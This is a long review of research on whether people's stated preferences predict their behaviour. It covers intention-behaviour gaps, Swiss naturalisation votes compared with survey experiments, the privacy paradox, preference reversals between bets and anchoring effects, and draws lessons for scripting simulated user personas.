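Even this may overstate how much intentions affect behavior, because someone who already runs every morning will also intend to run tomorrow. Experiments avoid the problem by changing some people's intentions and measuring whether their behavior changes too. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combines 47 such experiments. On average, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations raised the behavior by 0.36 standard deviations.

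Sheeran and Webb attribute most of the gap between intention and behavior to "inclined abstainers", people who intend to change and then don't. *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (Jackson, 2023) reports a meta-analysis in which the gap was 47.6%, while very few people exercised without intending to. People's statements about whether they plan to exercise are therefore more reliable when the answer is no.

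People can also fail to act on an intention because they forget, not because they have a hidden preference. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intention after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided.

The 0.53 for real people is well below the 0.92 that Zhang and colleagues found between their simulated characters' self-descriptions and behavior. But the comparison is rough because the characters responded to imagined situations, and real people might also look more consistent on a questionnaire than in life.

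### Swiss voters and their surveys

The best evidence that people act on the preferences they state comes from decisions about granting immigrants citizenship, a subject on which people have good reason to lie. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including sex, age, country of origin, education and language skills, and voted by secret ballot. Because researchers know what the leaflets contained, they can estimate how much each detail affected the result.

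*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) recreated these votes as a survey. A random sample of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities judged invented applicants whose details were varied at random. Each respondent completed ten tasks in one of five formats. Some formats were vignettes, which describe the applicant in a paragraph, like the leaflets, and others were conjoints, which list the details in a table. Some respondents saw one applicant at a time and others saw two. One group had to pick one of the two, while everyone else could accept or reject each applicant separately. The main comparison includes only respondents aged 30 or over who reported having voted in the referendums.

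In the real votes, origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education helped by only about 3 points. The formats differed in how well they recovered this pattern:

| Survey format | Average gap from the votes (points) | Largest gap (points) | Correlation with the votes' predictions | Respondents who accepted everyone |
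|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Two applicants, table, must pick one | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | not possible |
| Two applicants, paragraph | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |

The gaps cover 21 effects, such as the effect of being Turkish rather than Dutch. To calculate the correlation, Hainmueller and colleagues used each survey's results to predict the real applicants' rejection rates, then compared those predictions with ones based on the votes.

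The paired table did best on every measure here. It reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, even though the survey came over ten years after the votes and respondents might have wanted to hide their prejudice. The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet but showed no clear effect of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think attention explains the difference. People who saw pairs spent about 60% more time on the task, and fewer of them accepted every applicant, a response that gives the researcher no information about what matters to them.

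The results also depend on whom the researcher asks. When students and staff at a university in Zurich had to pick one of two applicants, the largest gap was 28 points and the correlation fell to 0.23. They did not penalize Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. People who are articulate and easy to recruit can give clear answers that don't represent the population being studied. The same could happen with synthetic users if the model playing them has picked up the views of one social group.

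Even the best survey format predicted that only about 21% of the actual applicants would be rejected, when the real figure was 37%. The survey showed how much one detail mattered relative to another, but not how many applicants would be accepted. This resembles the simulation that ranks everyone's price for location data correctly but sets every price too high.

The match also doesn't show whether any one voter acted on the preferences they stated. The ballots were secret, so only averages can be compared. Those averages could agree even if half the respondents were harsher in the voting booth than in the survey and the other half were gentler.

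### Is behavior the truer measure?

So far, stated preferences have been judged against behavior. That only makes sense if behavior is a good measure of what a person is like, and research on risk-taking gives reason for doubt. Psychologists usually ask people how willing they are to take risks, while economists often have them choose between lotteries or play a game for money. In one popular game, each pump of a simulated balloon earns the player more money but may burst the balloon.

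A retest means asking the same people the same question later to see how consistent their answers are. Frey and colleagues combined 39 measures of risk-taking into a general score. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking*, that score had a retest reliability of 0.85 after six months, and the behavioral tasks were less reliable. The comparison slightly favors the general score, because combining dozens of measures averages out the noise in each.

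Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a better test in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They analyzed 358 measures and 579,114 respondents, and estimated how much of the difference between people was not random error. They estimated 61% for statements about willingness to take risks, 60% for reports of how often people do risky things, and only 25% for behavioral tasks. The tasks came out lowest even though they had the advantage of including many rounds in most cases, while most of the self-reports were a single question.

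Different kinds of measure also hardly agree with each other, with average correlations of about 0.1 or lower. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because two noisy measures of the same thing can be expected to correlate as highly as the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for statements and tasks is √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. They suggest that the tasks may partly measure skill with numbers, and that a laboratory game is so structured that personality has little influence on behavior. When people describe themselves, they can draw on years of memories.

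A stable answer can still be false, since a timid person could call himself a risk-taker every year. But *How people know their risk preference* notes that measures of risk preference can help predict smoking, self-employment and owning stocks. Bagaïni and colleagues say some of the self-reports have shown this kind of predictive value, though they would like far more studies.

Some behavior can be measured reliably. People's reports of how much they smoke, a behavior repeated thousands of times, had a reliability of 0.91. A handful of choices in an unfamiliar setting is weak evidence, and a few clicks in a new app may be more like the balloon game than like smoking.

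### When words predict deeds

People's stated preferences predict their behavior best when the question names the specific act. *Single-Target Implicit Association Tests (ST-IAT) Predict Voting Behavior* describes a pretest for a study of two Swiss referendums, in which people's voting intentions correlated at 0.81 with their votes. The average correlation between intentions and behavior is 0.53. A referendum has a date and two possible answers, so a question about how someone will vote closely matches the act. A general question such as "Are you a person who takes risks?" is less specific, because it could refer to skiing, buying shares or remarrying.

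Sheeran and Webb report that experience with an action also makes intentions better predictors of it at first, because the intentions become more stable. With still more practice, the action becomes habitual and the intention matters less. Someone may intend to read each permission request but tap "allow" out of habit. Of the features of intentions that researchers have compared, stability over time best predicts whether people will act on them, better than how certain people say they are. Asking the same question twice, some weeks apart, may therefore be more useful than asking once how sure someone is.

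Choices are also less informative about preferences when people are inexperienced. Beshears and colleagues cite evidence that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and that paying a fee cuts the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. The newcomers' higher fees therefore don't reflect a preference for paying them. Schmidt and Bijmolt likewise found a larger hypothetical bias for specialty goods, which people buy after a lot of searching, than for other products.

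Real consequences seem to matter most for how much people approve or spend. With nothing at stake, the Swiss respondents weighed the applicants' details much as voters had, but they were too lenient overall, just as shoppers overstate what they would pay when the money is imaginary. Researchers have tried to correct for this by reminding people of their budgets or warning them about the bias. In Murphy and colleagues' analysis, these corrections helped in one version of the model and made no clear difference in another.

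Scripted personas don't bear the consequences of their choices. A simulated traveler who pays $200 for an upgrade still has just as much to spend on dinner, so even her purchases are more like survey answers than a real person's spending.

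## Does the privacy paradox show that people do not mean what they say?

People say in surveys that they value privacy highly, then hand over personal data for a small discount. The marketing researchers Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne named this gap the privacy paradox in 2007, in an article that compared what people intended to disclose with what they actually disclosed. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, Solove (2021) reports that a Google Scholar search for the phrase returned more than 8,000 results.

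What people do about privacy changes a great deal with small details of the situation, which makes it hard for anyone scripting a persona to rely on behavior alone. Some commentators still treat behavior as better evidence than surveys. The law professor James Cooper, whom Solove quotes, argues that surveys show only that privacy has some value, and that what matters is how willing people are to swap their data for other things. Since people swap it for little in return, Cooper concludes that most of them are comfortable with the bargain. If he is right, a scripted persona should ignore what people say about privacy and copy what they do.

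### Data for small rewards

Some of the early evidence came from an online shopping experiment in 2000. Sarah Spiekermann, Jens Grossklags and Bettina Berendt gave people a chatbot that asked many personal questions with little bearing on the purchase, such as how photogenic they were. Participants had signed a form agreeing to the sale of their data to an anonymous buyer. Most, including many who had said they worried about privacy, still disclosed enough in one session to build a fairly revealing profile.

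Solove also describes an experiment in Germany by Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch, in which people bought a DVD from one of two online stores. One store asked for their date of birth and monthly income, the other for their year of birth and favorite color. When the store that asked for income was one euro cheaper, nearly everyone bought from it, although 75% had said they had a very strong interest in data protection.

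*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports that in a version of the experiment with equal prices, participants showed no preference between the stores. This is harder to explain than choosing a store to save a euro. In the utility formula, any weight on privacy above zero should decide the choice when the prices are the same. So these buyers either saw nothing to lose in telling a DVD store their income, or didn't think about it.

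In the most famous of these experiments, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker had students choose among four digital wallets with different privacy features. According to Stanford News (2017), the order of the wallets on the page seemed to drive many of the choices, even against the students' stated preferences, and more detail about the privacy features made little difference. The researchers also offered one group a free pizza in return for the email addresses of three friends, and "an overwhelming majority" accepted. Students who had stated stronger privacy preferences behaved much like the rest.

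The pizza result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Measuring the pizza's effect requires comparing these students with others who got the same request but no pizza. If most people would give the addresses for nothing, the pizza changed little. The addresses also belonged to the students' friends, and a student who is careless with other people's privacy may still want much more than a pizza in exchange for her own.

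### The same two gift cards

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested whether people have a stable price for privacy. Over three weekend days, research assistants at the entrances of two women's clothing stores in a Pittsburgh-area mall offered shoppers a gift card for filling in a survey about spending. The survey was a decoy for the real experiment, in which shoppers chose between an anonymous $10 card and a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to their names.

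Some shoppers received one of the cards and could then swap it for the other. The rest started without a card and chose one after reading about both in one of two orders.

| Starting point | Shoppers | Took the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the $10 card | 71 | 52.1% |
| No card, $10 card described first | 83 | 42.2% |
| No card, $12 card described first | 60 | 26.7% |
| Holding the $12 card | 62 | 9.7% |

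The shoppers' choices varied from row to row, whereas a persona with fixed weights would take the same card in every row. Effort can't explain the variation, since swapping only meant dropping one card into a bin and picking up another within arm's reach. The shoppers also seem to have understood the choice, since 95.7% of a further group took the $12 card when it was the anonymous one. The difference between the two middle rows is less certain than the others, because the effect of description order was only borderline statistically significant.

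A shopper who starts with the anonymous card and keeps it has turned down $2, so her privacy seems to be worth at least $2 to her. If the same shopper had started with the $12 card and kept that, she would have declined to pay $2 for anonymity, and her privacy would seem to be worth less than $2. Nobody was in both groups, but the researchers assigned the starting cards at random, so the groups should have contained similar people. Subtracting 9.7% from 52.1% therefore suggests that at least 42 of every 100 shoppers would have kept their anonymity if they already had it, but would not have bought it.

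Acquisti and colleagues turn this into rough prices by assuming that anonymity was worth exactly $2 to everyone who chose it and nothing to everyone else. The average price is then 0.52 × $2 = $1.04 for shoppers who started with the anonymous card and $0.19 for those who started with the other. The first figure is about 5.5 times the second. For ordinary goods, people ask on average about 2.9 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumption, since a shopper who refuses $2 might have refused $20. The gap also varies across studies. In one by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein, which Solove cites, people would pay $5 a month for data privacy but wanted $80 a month to give it up. The default that Lin and Strulov-Shlain tested had a much smaller effect on valuations of Facebook data.

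This undermines Cooper's argument more than it undermines the surveys. Nine out of ten shoppers in one group seem hardly to care about being tracked, while about half in another seem to care, so behavior doesn't settle how much people value privacy. The shoppers' own explanations don't settle it either. Those who took the $10 card often wrote things like "Didn't want to be linked", and some with the $12 card wrote that they didn't mind if people knew what they bought. But they wrote this after choosing, and their starting card had plainly affected the choice. Some of them were probably explaining a choice they would have reversed if they had started with the other card.

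### Control and disclosure

People also disclose more when they feel in control of their data, even if the risk is greater. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein recruited 132 students to fill in profiles for what they believed was a new campus networking site, using a survey of 40 optional questions. Some students read that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a random half. The second group's profiles were half as likely to be published, yet these students answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

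The researchers found no clear difference in how much the two groups wrote about their courses in the open-ended questions. If the second group had shared less because a profile that might never appear wasn't worth filling in, they should have written less there too.

They then ran the experiment with 200 students and also varied who could see the site. Adding faculty to the student audience led students to answer fewer intrusive questions when publication was uncertain, but made much less difference when it was certain. In a third experiment, 134 people answered ten yes-or-no questions about behavior such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. Some read that answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. Others could tick a box to give permission, either once for the whole survey or separately for each question. The more explicit and detailed the control, the more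 people agreed to publish. One group had extra boxes for gender, age and country of birth, and everyone in it ticked all of them, although these details make an anonymous answer much easier to trace to a person.

Brandimarte and colleagues call this a control paradox. It differs from the privacy paradox because people's stated concern and behavior changed together. In the second experiment, students who expected random publication to fellow students reported more concern about privacy than those who expected certain publication to students and faculty. In the third, the groups with explicit control reported less concern, which accounted for part of the rise in disclosure. These people seem to have meant what they said, but their concern depended more on how much control they felt they had than on the actual danger.

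### Competing explanations

The simplest account, that people weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks and usually find the benefits greater, explains only some of their behavior. On the social media profiles that Zeynep Tufekci studied, the odds that a man gave his phone number were three times those for a woman, and Solove suggests that women were avoiding unwanted attention. The students Brandimarte studied skipped intrusive questions more often than harmless ones. But they disclosed less when the risk halved, and someone weighing risks should disclose more. Shoppers' choices also depended on which gift card they were already holding, which the account does not explain.

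Limited information explains more of the paradox. Solove reports a survey by Joseph Turow in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other companies. Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban found that people who seemed pragmatic about privacy tended to believe in legal protections that didn't exist. When they learned the truth, their choices came closer to those of people with the strictest views. Acquisti and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants paid somewhat more to buy from stores with better privacy protection, but only when the privacy information was prominent.

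But extra detail hardly affected the students choosing wallets, and many people don't want the information even when it is free. Svirsky (2025) offered participants a choice between a bonus of 50 cents and no bonus. They knew that one of the options would give away their Facebook profile and that a single click would show them which. Even so, 56% didn't click, and only 40% kept their profile private. When the loss of privacy was shown upfront, people would give up nearly an hour's wages to avoid it. People who were indifferent to privacy would have sold it cheaply in both versions. Many people seem to care about privacy when they have to think about it, but prefer to avoid doing so.

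Others may have given up on protecting their privacy. Solove argues that resignation is rational, because nobody can keep track of what thousands of organizations will do with their data over the years. This could explain why so few shoppers with the $12 card paid $2 for anonymity, since one untracked gift card doesn't stop the other tracking. But half of the shoppers who started with the anonymous card kept it, even though they faced the same tracking elsewhere.

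Resignation also fits badly with what happened on Facebook. Among users in Carnegie Mellon University's network in 2005, 86% showed their date of birth publicly that year, but only 22% did in 2009, according to Agenda Digitale. Hardly anyone on that network had changed the default search and visibility settings in 2005, whereas all but about 7% of a different sample in 2017 had changed their privacy settings. The comparison is rough, because people who chose to take part in the later study may have been unusually careful. Still, data from 2005 alone would have made these users look indifferent, when many of them may just have needed time to learn what could go wrong and where the settings were.

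The popular explanation among experimenters is present bias, the tendency to overweight the present that also makes people put off errands they sincerely planned to run. People get a discount today for sharing data, while any harm may come years later. Cofone points out that uncertainty would produce the same behavior, since people also give less weight to a harm that may never happen, and designed an online field experiment to distinguish the two explanations. People who expect to give in to temptation should want to commit themselves in advance, whereas people who are unsure about the risks should want to be free to change their minds. Cofone put a price on both commitment and flexibility and found that people's choices favored flexibility.

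The test is clever, but it can't fully exclude present bias, because only people who foresee their own temptation have a reason to pay for protection against it. The employees in the last section who planned to raise their savings and then didn't would presumably have seen no need for a commitment. Cofone's account also has to explain Svirsky's participants, who could have removed some of their uncertainty with one click. Cofone recommends more transparency about data practices and a right to have data deleted later. The deletion right looks more promising because it helps people who didn't read anything at the start.

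The remaining explanation is that people follow norms that depend on the setting. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this contextual integrity. In her account, sharing information respects privacy when it fits the setting's norms about what is appropriate to share and where the information may go next. A patient who tells her doctor about a rash hasn't traded away any privacy, but she would lose some if the doctor told her employer. On this view, knowing that someone disclosed information tells us little about whether they care about privacy.

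Several results support it, including the higher prices that Prince and Wallsten's respondents asked of their wireless carriers. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* reports that people are reluctant to share data when its resale is prominent, and that this is not explained by the number of parties with access or by the added risk. They seem to object to the sale itself. Solove cites a trust game by Kirsten Martin in which people were less willing to deal with a partner that had used an advertising network than with one that had used more private advertising, even when they could earn more from the first. In *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, Martin argues that it is a mistake to treat disclosure as proof that people are indifferent to privacy, and that doing so gives companies license to act against their customers' interests.

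Norms can't explain the gift card result, though. All the shoppers would be giving the same data to the same researchers for the same purpose, and they all had the same information and the same wait for their reward. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, in *Privacy and Behavioral Economics*, distinguish uncertainty about the consequences of disclosure from uncertainty about one's own preferences. The gift card result is easiest to understand as uncertainty about preferences. A shopper who has never considered what her purchase history is worth may base her answer on the card she is already holding.

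### Solove's objection

Solove thinks the privacy paradox needs no explanation because people's survey answers and their behavior in experiments concern different things, so they can't contradict each other. The survey answers are usually about privacy in general, whereas the behavior is one decision about particular data, a particular recipient and a particular risk. He compares this to someone who values the right to vote but stays home because the election in her district isn't competitive.

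Solove imagines a customer who tells an online bookstore the name of her favorite book for a $1 discount. Her choice shows only that she thought the risk of telling this store, on this occasion, was worth taking for $1. It doesn't show that she values privacy in general at $1, or even the privacy of this one fact. She might refuse a much larger sum if the book attacked her employer and the store planned to tell her boss. She may even accept so little because she expects privacy law to stop the store from misusing what she tells it.

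This explains the German DVD buyers well, including why they showed no preference when prices were equal. European law restricted how the stores could use information about a customer's income, so buyers may have seen almost no risk in disclosing it. A person can reasonably care strongly about data protection and also think that it is working.

The argument also applies to scripted personas. If a persona's profile describes her as privacy-minded and she then sells her location data for $3 a month, her choice doesn't contradict the profile. Real people can value privacy and still make that sale, so a judge model would be wrong to mark it as inconsistent. To predict the price she would accept, the simulator would also need information about the data, who receives it and how it is likely to be used.

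Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023), in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, reply that the gap doesn't disappear when the questions become specific. They cite studies in which people's attitudes to app privacy didn't predict which apps they downloaded, and their concerns about public posts didn't match what they posted. Norberg and her co-authors had compared behavior with intentions to disclose, which are more specific than general attitudes. Colnago and colleagues also think part of the dispute is about the word "paradox", which can mean a real contradiction or only an apparent one. Solove's explanations rule out a real contradiction but don't remove the gap.

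Solove's argument works against studies that compare a general worry with a single purchase, such as the chatbot experiment. It is weaker when people state an intention about a particular disclosure and then do something else. Even then, the gap doesn't show that they were insincere. People don't act on almost half of their intentions to exercise, yet few researchers conclude that they never wanted to exercise.

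### People who say they don't care

The evidence is mixed on whether people consistently claim to care about privacy more than they do, which we would expect if such claims were mainly a way to sound responsible. Kokolakis (2017) reviewed the research in *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* and found studies that support the paradox and others that challenge it. Colnago and colleagues looked for the opposite mismatch, in people who dismiss privacy but protect it anyway. One of their examples is the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who had seemed to belittle concerns about online privacy. When a law professor's students then compiled a file on him from the internet, including his home address and his wife's personal email address, Scalia called it "perfectly legal, abominably poor judgment".

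To see how often people dismiss privacy concerns yet protect their privacy, researchers first surveyed 60 Americans online about what they did to protect it, and listed the answers. Another 255 people then each reported whether they did ten things drawn at random from the list. Three days later, 73 of them responded to 25 general statements about privacy and to statements about the things they had reported doing. The vast majority of participants did most of the things on the list, and a majority showed at least some mismatch between a dismissive view and a protective habit.

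With so many statements and behaviors, mismatches had many chances to appear, and the behavior was self-reported. So the majority figure doesn't mean that most people who dismiss privacy secretly value it. The follow-up with 49 participants is more informative because the researchers asked them to explain the mismatches. Some had taken seemingly protective steps for reasons unrelated to privacy. Others had views about when concern was appropriate that were too complicated for a general statement to express.

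Colnago and colleagues also suggest that some people may feel unconcerned because they have already taken precautions. If so, interpreting "not worried about privacy" as "will share anything" would mistake their caution for indifference. For example, a user who switched off location sharing on her phone a year ago might truthfully tell an assistant that she isn't worried, then refuse when it asks her to turn it back on.

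## Do people have tradeoffs to report, or do they form them when asked?

Instability like that in the gift card experiment also appears outside privacy decisions. Psychologists have found it in choices about small sums of money, with all the odds stated. The best-known example is the preference reversal, in which someone chooses one option over another and then puts a higher price on the one she turned down. A persona scripted with a single exchange rate can't produce this reversal.

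### Two bets worth the same

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of bets that pay nearly the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

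Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. All of this was imaginary. The results for six pairs were:

| | Higher price on the safe bet | Higher price on the long shot |
|---|---|---|
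| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safe bet about half the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference on every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, pricing the long shot higher. Students rated their preferences just as strong on the pairs they reversed as on the others, so they don't seem to have been indifferent between the bets.

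No set of weights fits both answers. If we ignore the small losses, we can score each bet as w_c × chance of winning + w_a × amount to win. The safe bet scores 0.99w_c + 4w_a and the long shot scores 0.33w_c + 16w_a. The safe bet scores higher when 0.66w_c is more than 12w_a, which means w_c / w_a is above about 18.2. Someone who chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher would need a ratio both above and below 18.2.

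A more sophisticated formula for valuing the bets wouldn't explain this. Suppose a student says the long shot is worth $5 to him and the safe bet $3.90. If he prefers $5 to $3.90, he should also prefer the long shot, whatever formula he used.

Careless answers could produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether they could produce this table. Suppose that people truly prefer the safe bet in a proportion p of cases, and that they slip at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Call the four cells of the table a, b, c and d, reading across. Then

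p × (1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The table gives a value of about 0.29 for p × (1 − p), which can never be more than 0.25, its value when p is 0.5. So no rates of carelessness fit the table. Even at p = 0.5, slips should make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but the actual rates were 42.5% and 3.1%.

### Attempts to make reversals disappear

The effect persisted in a further experiment, in which 14 students played the bets for cash on a roulette wheel after careful training in why they should name honest prices. They answered every question three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and encouraged them to reconsider. Six students still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes.

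In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student was asked three times to choose between a safe bet with a top prize of 400 points and a long shot with a top prize of 1,600. He chose the safe bet every time. But he priced the long shot higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points, compared with 400 for the safe bet.

Such a person can lose points indefinitely. Using his last prices, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he likes better, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trick, which is called a money pump. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about the money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected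 their true feelings.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including on bets that lose money on average.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that preference reversals came from flaws in the psychologists' methods. They listed many possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, and participants' suspicion of psychologists, and designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to rule them out. Participants still reversed their preferences, and did so somewhat more often when real money was at stake.

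### Weights that depend on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjusting downward for everything else. The safe bet needs hardly any adjustment, but the long shot needs a lot, and people don't adjust enough. People choosing between two bets don't have this starting point.

An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference was unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses affected choices but not prices. One student, reminded that a bet he had priced was far more likely to lose than win, admitted he hadn't been thinking about the odds.

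*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) extended this idea beyond gambling. In one of its problems, about 600 people die in traffic accidents each year. One safety program would reduce this to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and another would reduce it to 570 for $12 million. Roughly two-thirds of participants chose the more expensive program, which would save 70 more people for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each.

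Other participants did a matching task, in which they saw the same programs with one number missing, such as the cost of the more expensive one, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Anyone willing to spend more than $614,000 per life should have written a cost above $55 million. Only about 4% gave answers that favored saving more lives.

The paper's explanation is that people who have to choose tend to choose the option that does better on the more important attribute, here lives. Matching makes them work out how much of one attribute makes up for another, so the cost counts for more. It is therefore risky to take a persona's exchange rate from one kind of study and use it in a different kind of task. A rate based on the prices people name for their data could be wrong for their choices between two privacy settings, even if the study recorded those prices perfectly.

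### Adding an option or an owner

People's choices can also depend on which other options are available. In *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992), people choosing between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240 split evenly. When another group could also choose a still better camera at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and only 22% chose the cheapest. This is the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it becomes the middle one.

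In the attraction effect, more people choose an option when a similar but worse one is also offered. In the same paper, 36% of people chose an elegant pen over $6 in cash. When a plainly inferior pen was added, hardly anyone chose it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46%. A fixed formula would give the elegant pen and the cash the same scores with or without the inferior pen.

However, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found in *The Limits of Attraction* that the attraction effect mostly depends on describing the options with numbers, and rarely appears when people see or experience them. A simulated user reads every option as text, so a model that learned the effect from written examples might show it more often than people do in a shop.

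Owning something also affects how much people value it, as it did with the gift cards. Economists call this the endowment effect. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave some people a mug and asked what they would sell it for. The median price was $7.12. Other people chose between a mug and various sums of money, and they valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, so the difference must come from how they saw the choice.

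The prices people put on bets also depend on whether they are buying or selling. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, people selling long shots asked on average $3.56 more than the expected value, while people buying them offered 4 cents below it. Although the buyers and sellers were different people pricing different bets, this gap fits the finding that buyers reversed their preferences less often than sellers.

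### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

If people make up a price on the spot, an irrelevant number might influence it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy one.

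The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

The students could have been unsure how good the keyboard was, so the next experiment used something people could sample completely, a 30-second high-pitched scream played through headphones. The researchers asked some of the 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Participants then set the lowest payment they would accept for screams of different lengths. The 10-cent group wanted 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group wanted 60. Both groups asked for more when the scream lasted longer, and the ratios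 between their prices for different lengths were about the same.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices and that their first answer narrows it. Someone might consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an average bottle of wine. If she agrees to pay $25, she must then value a rare bottle at more than $25. Her later choices will be consistent with each other even if the first was nearly random.

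Another of their experiments tested this by giving people three different sounds, each with its own starting price. One group got starting prices of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other got them in reverse order. For the last sound, the group that had started at 90 cents still wanted more than the other group (63 cents against 45), even though it had just been offered 10 cents and the other group 90.

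The starting price seems to have affected the dollar value people put on the noise more than how much they disliked it. In a version with screams of up to ten minutes, people with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and people with low ones asked for $3.55. But when they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, their social security numbers made no clear difference. People may likewise know that they mind sharing their bank balance more than their location, as Prince and Wallsten's respondents did, without knowing what either is worth in dollars.

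Even whether people like or dislike something may be open to suggestion. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005), researchers asked some students whether they would pay to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. The first group then offered to pay for the reading, while the second asked to be paid to listen.

### Weaker effects in later studies

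Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the large effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment with students in a laboratory. In their first experiment, where people set selling prices, the correlations between the random number and the price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. Only one of the six new correlations was statistically significant. The ratio between the top and bottom fifths for the keyboard was about 1.2, compared with 3.5 in the original. When people set buying prices, as in the original, the correlations were close to zero.

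The procedures differed slightly. A computer generated the random numbers, and the participants were mostly undergraduates who hadn't been taught the pricing method in class. But if such small changes can remove the effect, it can't be a general feature of how people value keyboards.

In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the annoying-sound experiment and found a smaller effect, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

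Anchoring probably has some effect overall. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early reports. The effect was larger outside the laboratory and when the starting number could seem informative, such as a price someone else had paid. Real financial incentives made no discernible difference. A later replication, recorded in FORRT's entry on *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing*, tested the effect on what residents would pay for equipment to manage water runoff. It estimated an effect of 3.4%, with a plausible range from −3.4% to 10%, and rejected an effect of the original size.

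The replications don't cast doubt on preference reversals, though. Fudenberg and colleagues found no anchoring when people priced lotteries, and suggest that experience with risky choices about money might make preferences more stable. Yet reversals are easiest to produce with lotteries. People can ignore an irrelevant number and still weigh a bet's prize differently when they price the bet than when they choose between bets.

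### Three ways to keep stable preferences

Plott came to think that people have consistent preferences but have to discover them, a view he set out in 1996 as the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, and that their choices come to reflect what they really want once they have practice, feedback and a reason to care about the result. If he is right, a first-time user's answer about location sharing would be a poor guide to what she will want after a year with the app.

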